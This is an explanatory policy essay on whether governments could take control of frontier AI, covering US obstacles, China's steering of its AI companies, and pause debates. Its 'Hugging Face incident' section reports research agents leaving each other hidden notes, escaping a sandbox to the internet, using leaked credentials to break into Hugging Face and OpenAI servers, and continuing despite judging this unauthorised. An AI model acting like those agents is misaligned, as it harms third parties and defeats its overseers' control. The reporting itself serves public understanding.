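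### Would the staff stay?

Nobody has tested what frontier researchers would do if the government took over their company. The nearest case is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Those employees were defending a popular leader and the value of their shares, so they might behave differently towards a government. Still, they organised within a weekend, and Microsoft was ready to hire them all.

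If the government took over every American developer, researchers would have fewer other places to work. But some would be rich enough to stop working, and others could join foreign companies or start businesses in other fields, so the government would still have to persuade them to stay.

Pay would be one difficulty. The main federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, while Epoch AI describes Mark Zuckerberg offering researchers enormous pay packages. The government could get around the scale by hiring a contractor to run the project, as it does at Sandia National Laboratories. It would also have to replace the company shares that make up much of researchers' pay, or give researchers another reason to stay, such as patriotism or access to more compute than anyone else has.

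Getting staff security clearances would be harder to solve with money. The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens, although it can grant a foreigner limited access to particular secrets. Little public information exists on how many staff at frontier AI companies are foreign, but the number is probably large. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the careers of leading AI researchers in 2022 and found that 38% of those at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of those researchers have since become citizens and the count included universities as well as companies.

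Even citizens would have to wait for clearance, and top-secret clearances have often taken more than half a year, a long time in AI. A government in a hurry could start people on unclassified work or relax its rules, as the Manhattan Project did. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. The project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

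AI may make staff less important. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If models come to do most of the research, a government that seizes a company's weights and chips will get more of what makes the company productive. But heavy use by expert researchers does not show that the agents could do the work without them.

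For now, losing a few dozen people who know how to run the largest training jobs could do more damage than losing a data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question how a national project could bring in existing developers.

### Who would keep paying?

The companies no longer earn enough to pay for their expansion. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $556.9 billion, while their operations produced $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. In the latest quarter only Microsoft covered its spending from operations, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. The others used savings or raised money.

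Investors provide that money because they expect a profit. If the government seized one company and paid little for it, shareholders and lenders would fear that the others were next and could stop funding them too. Replacing the four largest companies' investment would cost more than $720 billion a year, which is most of the annual US defence budget. A new owner would also inherit the companies' commitments to future purchases, which for Google alone totalled $924 billion at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald.

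The effect would depend on the terms. A government might reassure lenders by paying a fair price and guaranteeing to buy computing for years. It can also borrow far more than any company.

Private investment could also fall without any seizure. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If investment fell, a state programme with a steady budget could catch up, and some companies might welcome the state as a partner.

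### How far behind is the government?

The US government can already use some of the best models as soon as the public can, or sooner. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos before the public could. As long as the companies cooperate, the government has almost no lag in using AI, although it may not see everything they have in their laboratories.

Without the companies' cooperation, the US government could run a model whose weights anyone can download. The best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the hacking ability that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That gives a rough idea of how far behind the government would be if every American developer refused to supply it. But the comparison covers only hacking, and American security agencies might not trust a Chinese model.

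Building a frontier model alone would leave the government further behind. The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* found that El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus in early 2025. The leading private machines had been growing 2.7-fold a year, so the time they would take to grow from El Capitan's size to that of Colossus is

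ln(1 / 0.22) / ln(2.7) ≈ 1.5 years.

The leading public machines had been growing only 1.9-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest public machine at the end of 2026, El Capitan's successor, would have about 12% of the leading company's computing power, putting it just over two years behind. This comparison covers only chips, and the government would also have to assemble a team. El Capitan's main job is to simulate nuclear weapons, so the government could not use all of it to train models without neglecting that work.

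A reasonable guess is that a US state programme working alone would be two or three years behind the leading companies, unless something slowed the companies down. The evidence for this is weak. No government has published a frontier model that outsiders could compare with the companies' models, and the gap could be smaller if there are secret projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that American and Chinese companies have built virtually all of the top-ranked models. That is consistent with state projects being well behind, but few governments have spent enough to show what they could do.

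A government that seized a leading company would start with almost no lag, then fall behind at a rate that depended on how many researchers left and how much new compute it could buy. jhallard's scenario, in which the model is soon outdated, assumes that the government cannot build a successor. If it kept most of the staff and had a steady supply of chips, it might keep up for much longer. A two-year lag is large at the current pace, because a company that increases its compute fourfold each year will have 16 times as much after two years.

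## How do China and other states direct their AI companies?

China's leading models come from private companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Their American rivals are also private, but the Chinese government has far more ways to influence its companies. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that the term fits China better than "nationalisation".

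### Meetings and registration

The Chinese Communist Party has branches inside most large private companies, and officials also tell companies in person what they want. President Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in 2025, as the newsletter High Capacity notes. In the summer of 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Such meetings usually produce no published order, so a company has nothing to challenge in court and outsiders cannot tell how much it changed its plans.

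Companies must also register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export-control list. It told companies to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, while it consulted on the final rules.

Under the proposal, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three thresholds:

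- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

By late October no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four models had passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third is vague enough to cover many successful models, because ranking organisations disagree and the draft does not specify which one to use.

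By 22 October, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration took them six days at most, so it does not yet seem to be much of a barrier. ChinaTalk thinks the government is using it to gather information before deciding what to license.

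The Chinese draft is in one respect milder than the US action in June, when the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's remote use of Anthropic's models as an export. Under the draft, foreigners could still use a controlled model through a website or app, and the company would need a licence only to transfer the technology or run the model on servers abroad. Models whose weights are already public would be exempt.

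### Security and data reviews

Manus makes AI agents, programs that independently carry out tasks such as market research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. According to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, people familiar with the matter said the company had not asked Chinese regulators for approval. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

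China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. In March regulators summoned two of the founders to Beijing, and the authorities later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale.

The Irish Times' *China blocks Meta's $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026) reports that officials had considered using export, foreign investment and competition rules. A person briefed on the decision thought it was mainly a warning to others, because a completed deal is so hard to reverse. But in August Manus announced that it would become independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). An American buyer and a company based in Singapore had obeyed a Chinese order, and the travel ban on Manus's founders probably helped. The October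 draft would make such cases simpler, since a company would need an export licence to put Chinese technology under foreign control, even if it had moved abroad first.

Data rules let the state investigate a company even when it is not selling anything. In September 2026 China's cyberspace regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

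### Limits on travel

China already restricts some AI researchers' travel, a step Cheng and Katzke imagined the US government taking towards soft nationalisation. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to go abroad. State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but it is unusual for the government to restrict travel by employees of private companies. It selects them by their importance to the country as well as their rank. InternetUA reports that by late September the rule also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives.

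These limits protect what a company's staff know, but they may make Chinese companies less attractive to work for. Ambitious engineers may leave early, before the state considers them important enough to restrict.

### Chips and state customers

The government can influence what a company trains by controlling which chips it uses. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, President Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted China to develop its own. Trump had approved the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right, Beijing put its chip industry ahead of its AI developers, which are short of computing power.

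The state also supplies compute. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in it, and the current five-year plan provides for government purchases and leasing of computing services. The Cairo Review predicts that this kind of infrastructure will give the state as much control as ownership would. A developer that relies on a state data centre has good reason to follow the state's priorities.

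AI companies depend on state customers in a similar way. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the three big state-owned telecoms companies began offering it through their cloud services, and local governments in Shenzhen used it for administrative tasks. These contracts brought DeepSeek users and prestige but gave officials no formal say in its research.

### A small stake with a vote

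DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, raising about $7.4 billion. Commercial investors such as Tencent received no voting rights and cannot sell their shares for five years. The government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in only about $150 million but received voting rights and can sell at any time, according to Outlook Business's *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

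At a valuation of more than $50 billion, $150 million buys about 0.3% of DeepSeek. Liang kept roughly 84% control, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, so the fund cannot outvote him. CIW advises companies that deal with DeepSeek to treat both Liang and Beijing as their real counterparties. That overstates the power of the shares but fairly describes the government's wider influence. Board seats can make small stakes more powerful. When a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, it also gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

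State money became more prominent in DeepSeek's second funding round in October, which raised nearly $16 billion. Company records from November list the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports.

Beijing is closer than Washington to being able to routinely overrule companies on the training, release and use of AI models. Its power is clearest over releases, because companies have to register their services. There is less public evidence of officials telling a company what to train. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work, while American companies supply models to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.

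### Why Beijing might not want to own them

Owning the companies would give Beijing little extra power over them and could damage what makes them useful. The Cairo Review argues that frontier AI in China depends on young researchers, commercial customers, open research and fierce competition between companies in several cities. A nationalised developer might lose its best staff, work more slowly and spend its time reporting to officials. Chinese policy documents show that the government knows this, since they stress better pay, free movement of staff between companies and research institutes, and support for private business.

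DeepSeek recently lost three important researchers, one each to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. CIW thinks Liang raised money mainly to give employees share options with a clear value. If a government absorbed DeepSeek and could not match such offers, the company might lose more staff.

Travel limits weaken this argument a little, because researchers who don't want to work for the state may find it hard to go abroad. But a state that took over all the leading companies would still end the competition that has pushed them to improve.

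### Could China centralise after a shock?

A government that prefers steering may change its mind in a crisis. The Cairo Review gives five conditions under which Beijing might consider harsher measures:

- A company becomes indispensable but resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious cyberattack, biological incident or political upheaval.
- War over Taiwan, or new sanctions, threatens the supply of chips.
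- An American developer crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Companies move computing or ownership abroad in ways Beijing will not accept.

The American breakthrough may be the most important of these. It could come from a US project meant to protect American security, as in the security dilemma between the two countries. Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, worries that a government that starts taking AGI seriously late will accept greater dangers to catch up. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* begins with this worry.

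China would face fewer obstacles to a sudden takeover of its AI companies than the United States would. The party does not need to win over an independent legislature, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to block a decision by the top leadership. Officials already know the companies well.

Merging could also help China overcome its shortage of chips. By one estimate, combining US companies' chips would give the largest US project four or five times as much compute. If the same were true in China, its largest known training run could grow from about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. This comparison is rough because Chinese companies may divide their chips differently.

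But the Manus case suggests that even a powerful state needs time to reorganise companies. Beijing took about three months to order Manus to separate from its buyer, and Manus announced the separation more than three months after that. Merging rival research teams and computer systems would be harder than separating one start-up. The Cairo Review predicts that even in a crisis Beijing would first try stricter licensing, compulsory access to models, control over compute and partnerships with state companies. These steps could direct most of the country's research towards a single goal without changing who owns the companies.

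### Does China have a national project for general AI?

Official Chinese documents mention AGI but do not announce a single project to build it. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 promises to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the draft wording reported by Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The promise takes up less than half a sentence of the 140-page document, as *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out.

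The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian notes that the plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so the drafters probably meant AGI. The plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" applies to quantum technology and other fields as well as AI.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, sees a much stronger commitment to AGI. He argues that it is a top-priority project in an increasingly centralised planning system, in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies turn research into products. He cites Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the advantage in AI, and the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. But Xi was speaking about AI in general, and the passages Johnson quotes from the plan are mostly about using AI in industry, science and public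 services.

His better evidence is that Beijing's government helped found an institute for general AI in 2020 and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in 2025. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) add in *Wuhan's AI Development* that leading state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. The state therefore does fund AGI research, but unlike a Manhattan Project, it spreads the money over several cities and methods.

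Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. In her account, scientists and companies are promoting the idea of AGI to officials, who care more about uses such as making up for a shrinking workforce. Her account fits the public documents better than Johnson's reading, though a secret programme would not appear in them. Companies can also make progress without officials talking about AGI. In February 2026, MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code.

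### India, the Gulf and Europe

Other governments are spending public money on AI without directing a frontier developer. India's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, gives domestic companies subsidised computing. Kalash cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return for public support. He thinks the principle matters more than the size of the stake, because a state that pays for a company's compute could regularly ask for shares. The stake would make India part-owner of a company it had helped to create, but would not by itself let India decide what Sarvam builds.

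The Gulf states invest in AI mainly through sovereign wealth funds. Saudi Arabia's fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, which the state owns and can therefore direct. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States. This gives MGX a financial interest in OpenAI's expansion but no evident power over its models.

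The European Union concentrates on public computing. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and in April it raised the planned number to as many as five. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, while OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The newest chips are more powerful than an H100, so the real gap would be smaller, but the European centres would have to serve many companies and researchers. To turn them into a frontier programme, European governments would have to reserve much of their capacity for one team, pay for new chips every year and decide who controls the resulting model.

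## Would a pause let governments catch up and take control?

A pause is a halt to the training of more capable models, for a fixed time or until someone lifts it. Most people who want one fear that companies will lose control of their AI systems. Some critics fear that a pause would put those systems in the hands of governments. If governments had to build frontier models alone, they would be perhaps two or three years behind the companies. The dispute intensified in the second half of 2026, after some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers.

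### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used fewer safeguards in these tests than in its public products. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In the main test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

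OpenAI intended each agent, a copy of a model working on one task, to work alone and without internet access. But in May some agents started leaving notes for one another on a server that OpenAI used to install software, and they found a way to reach the internet through it. Their activity crashed the server in early July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which wiped the notes, but the people leading the repair did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board.

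Agents stuck on the hardest tasks then looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them with the rest. Over the following days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and broke into OpenAI's own research network. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued. OpenAI detected the activity through a security alert on 19 July.

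OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, delayed its main training runs and called the incident a "warning shot". It also said it would pace the development of new capabilities when its safeguards needed time to keep up.

### From pacing to a ban

In September Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that since about the summer AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and that this development could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could hijack computers across the entire internet.

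Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand, so he believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, who would have the same access as employees and could check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic has committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says none of this means halting training. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges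 slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed him, and also describes his idea of a "speed limit" on how fast AI may improve itself.

The companies would do the pacing, but they would need the state's help. Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators, and he expects some agreements between competitors to be legally difficult without government support. He had already proposed in June that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that independent testers find too dangerous (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

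The White House showed little interest. President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, and his September accord left the companies to supervise themselves.

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

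### How a pause could help the state

The argument that a pause leads to state control runs like this:

1. While the companies keep training, the state stays behind them and depends on them for the best models.
2. A pause stops the companies for long enough to change this.
3. During the pause, the state continues its own work, gains new powers over the companies, or makes a plan to take them over.
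4. A state that has gained such a position will not give it up when the pause ends.
5. A pause therefore makes state control of frontier AI more likely than continued private development would.

A compulsory pause is already a form of state control, since the government overrules companies on what they may train. But being able to stop a company gives a government much less control than being able to direct it. In June 2026, the US government stopped the use of two Anthropic models and still could not make the company accept the Pentagon's terms.

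Anyone arguing that a pause would let governments take control must also show that it would make a takeover more likely, because governments could take over without a pause too.

### A security exemption

Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on technology. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a pause had a similar exemption, defence and intelligence agencies could keep training larger models while every civilian project was paused.

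In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He expects that an exemption would push AI work from the civilian sector into the military. This might lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power, and perhaps less competent alignment work.

Exempting military work from a pause would also remove some of the obstacles to building a state programme. A company that could not train new models for its customers would have idle chips and researchers, and a military contract would be the only lawful way to put them to work on a bigger model. The government would therefore not have to seize them. Researchers who would never leave a company for a government salary might agree to work on a secret contract if they would otherwise have to stop building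 bigger models.

This is a serious danger, but lawmakers can avoid it by making the pause bind the state as well. Congress could forbid the Pentagon from funding training runs above the limit. States have accepted such limits on their own weapons before. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground applied to the governments that ran the tests.

Checking that a government obeys a pause is harder. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect that an AI accident that killed many people would lead the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a halt. But they say the technology to verify China's compliance with confidence does not exist yet (Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). If neither government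 trusts the other to stop, each will want to exempt itself, even if it tells its companies to stop.

### An apparatus of control

To enforce a pause, a government has to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what those chips are running. It also needs inspectors and the power to shut down a data centre. Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement apparatus could make the future more totalitarian. Opponents of a pause similarly argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would eventually need something close to a worldwide police state, because cheaper computing would let more and more people train dangerous models.

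In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, explains why enforcing a pause gets harder over time. Governments can monitor chips much more easily than they can monitor research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips that inspectors miss become more powerful.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pause bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and that each year better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability. After ten years, a run of about 10²³ operations, fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, could produce a model as capable as the original limit allowed. To keep the pause equally strict, a government would have to monitor thousands of organisations instead of a few.

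How intrusive enforcement becomes therefore depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. For a pause of a year or two, inspectors could concentrate on a few data centres too large to hide, which would take far less surveillance than a ban lasting decades.

Ending a pause may concentrate more power than starting one, because someone has to judge when the safety work is good enough to continue. Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and an authority's approval of the next step "green-lighting". He thinks an international body could hardly green-light development unless its member states shared their algorithms and other secrets, which would push AI development towards a single centre. A national body would decide which companies could resume and on what conditions, giving it a lasting say over training even if nobody had planned a takeover.

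### More time for officials

A pause could also help a government by giving officials time to understand what frontier AI can do for them. Bostrom adds that campaigning for a pause draws attention to the technology's strategic importance and could intensify competition between states.

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the June shutdown, American officials at the end of 2026 hardly need a pause to notice that AI matters, though they might have in 2023. They still lack money and a workable plan for taking control, and a pause would give them time to seek both.

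But the extra time would also help Congress and the courts restrain the executive branch. An agency can act within a day, as the June letter to Anthropic showed, while Congress usually needs months to pass a law and even a hurried court case can take weeks. When AI changes quickly, the executive branch can act before anyone else has agreed on the facts. A slower pace gives legislators a chance to write limits on state power before an emergency. Amodei argues more generally that society needs time to deliberate about how people use AI.

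The effect of a delay would depend on how Congress used it. Passing exemptions and appropriations would help the security agencies, while passing rules for those agencies would restrain them.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom is open to some pauses. His paper asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

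His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

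Waiting can still be better than launching now, because safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the current death rate, 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t*\* = (1 / *r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the formula gives a delay of about two and a half years. If the same risk falls by only 10% a year, the delay is about eight months, because waiting then does little to improve safety while people continue to die. Much longer delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate.

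In a later version of the model, safety improves fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom therefore favours what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then often pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

All of this assumes that someone can choose the date freely. Bostrom says that nobody can, and that a clumsy attempt could do harm. Besides the security exemption, the apparatus of control and the rivalry between states, he lists eleven ways for a pause, or a campaign for one, to go wrong:

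- It comes too early, looks pointless and makes people unwilling to pause later.
- It produces paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks.
- The work continues underground or in less careful countries.
- Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to those who gave them.
- States sign an agreement, then cheat or accuse each other of cheating.
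- The economy falls into recession and people fight harder over what is left.
- The world spends longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI, and to other risks that better AI could have reduced.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- Some campaigners become extreme or violent.
- AI companies and officials close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
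- A short pause turns into a permanent ban.

Bostrom calls the possibilities on this list plausible but does not estimate how likely they are, so the list cannot show that a typical pause would do more harm than good. He also mentions benefits, such as more money for safety research.

People disagree most sharply about whether a pause would become permanent. Germany suspended work at its older nuclear reactors for three months in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. But scientists who stopped certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them within two years. The researcher Katja Grace thinks people worry too much about permanence. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares them to someone who is on fire but does not want the fire put out, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe,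 people will not forget about it. Bostrom would reply that those in charge may always find a reason to wait a little longer, especially if one dominant power or international body controls the timing and no competitor can force it to resume.

### Who orders the pause

Whether a pause strengthens the state depends heavily on who imposes it. Bostrom compares three cases.

| Who stops | What it does to state power | What ends the pause |
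|---|---|---|
| The leading company, by choice | Requires no new agency or powers | A competitor catches up |
| All companies in one country, by government order | Raises the risk of militarisation and of a coup from inside the government | The government's decision, perhaps later than it should be |
| All countries, by agreement | Could avoid militarisation if it covers everyone, but could lead towards a global totalitarian system | The members' decision, which may never come |

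Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading company relatively attractive, but such a pause can last only as long as the company's lead. He thinks the current leader, whichever company it is, is a few months ahead. Competitors might also agree to pause if the danger were obvious, perhaps with some government encouragement.

A pause ordered by a government could last longer. Bostrom thinks officials who imposed one for practical reasons would be more likely to lift it than politicians who owed their power to a movement against AI. A government could instead allow any system that met a safety standard. He considers this better in theory, but a precise enough standard would be difficult to write.

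A worldwide ban has an advantage over a national one because it could cover every country's military. If it were weakly enforced, though, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom also describes a more modest arrangement for a close race, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This seems to give states the least new power of the government-led options, since it would need few inspectors and expire by itself.

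### How long would the state need?

A simple calculation shows when a pause would be long enough for a state to catch up. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the state's best model is as good as the companies' best model was *G* months ago. During the pause the state advances at a fraction *s* of the frontier's old speed, and the companies advance at a fraction *r*. The state catches up after

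*G* / (*s* − *r*) months.

If the companies stop completely, *r* is zero and the time is *G* / *s*.

| State's lag | State's speed (*s*) | Companies' speed (*r*) | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1 | 0 | 18 months |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 0 | 36 months |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 0.25 | 72 months |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 0.5 or more | Never |

A six-month pause would do little to help the state catch up. If the state advanced at half the speed of progress before the pause, it would close three months of an 18-month gap. Amodei's pacing might not help at all, because the companies would still be advancing, and the state would never catch up unless it moved faster than they did. Even the pauses of months or a few years that Bostrom recommends could end before a state working alone had caught up.

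The leading public supercomputers have grown 1.9-fold a year and the leading private ones 2.7-fold, which suggests that *s* is roughly ln(1.9) / ln(2.7), or 0.65. At that speed, a state two or three years behind would need three to five years to catch up with companies that had stopped advancing.

But a pause could change the speeds. If an exempt state programme hired the companies' idle researchers and rented their data centres, it might move at least as fast as the companies had. If the pause applied to the state too, *s* would be zero and the gap would stay the same.

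A pause might also permanently slow the companies down. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI, the long-term fall in the price of computing and the growth of investment. On this view, a pause would scare off investors who would be hard to win back, so it would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. The post warns that humanity might then never build superintelligence, but its argument also suggests how a state could gain ground, since a government can keep paying for research when private investors will not. The argument seems too simple, though, because better algorithms also drive progress, and Carlsmith expects them to keep improving during a pause.

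These figures matter little if the state seizes the companies' weights, because its lag in using AI would disappear as soon as it had a working copy. That copy would soon be out of date during a race, but would stay at the frontier throughout a pause. A pause therefore makes seizure more valuable and the state's ability to build a successor less important.

Foreign governments could benefit from a pause in the same way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause in algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. But he fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its release, someone would steal it or it would leak (thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Companies would have to improve their security before or during the pause, and they would probably need the government's help.

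### When one company stops alone

Some campaigners want companies to stop developing AI without waiting for a law or for their competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander criticises this strategy, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in *Against SURA*. He defines it as the view that companies worried about alignment should stop, their employees should quit and even countries should restrict AI, whatever anyone else does. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, published on thezvi, includes his definition and arguments.

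Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, safety will depend partly on how much the leading companies care about alignment, and he thinks telling the most careful companies and employees to leave the field would make matters worse. thezvi disagrees, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit and raise the alarm do have an effect.

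If Alexander is right, a unilateral stop could also make a later state takeover more dangerous. The government would build its programme around the companies that had not stopped, and the most careful developers would have less influence over that programme. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon showed that it would rather drop a supplier than accept terms it dislikes.

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander is attacking a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training runs on terms it sets itself, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if no other company pauses. Irving also doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise that they will pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

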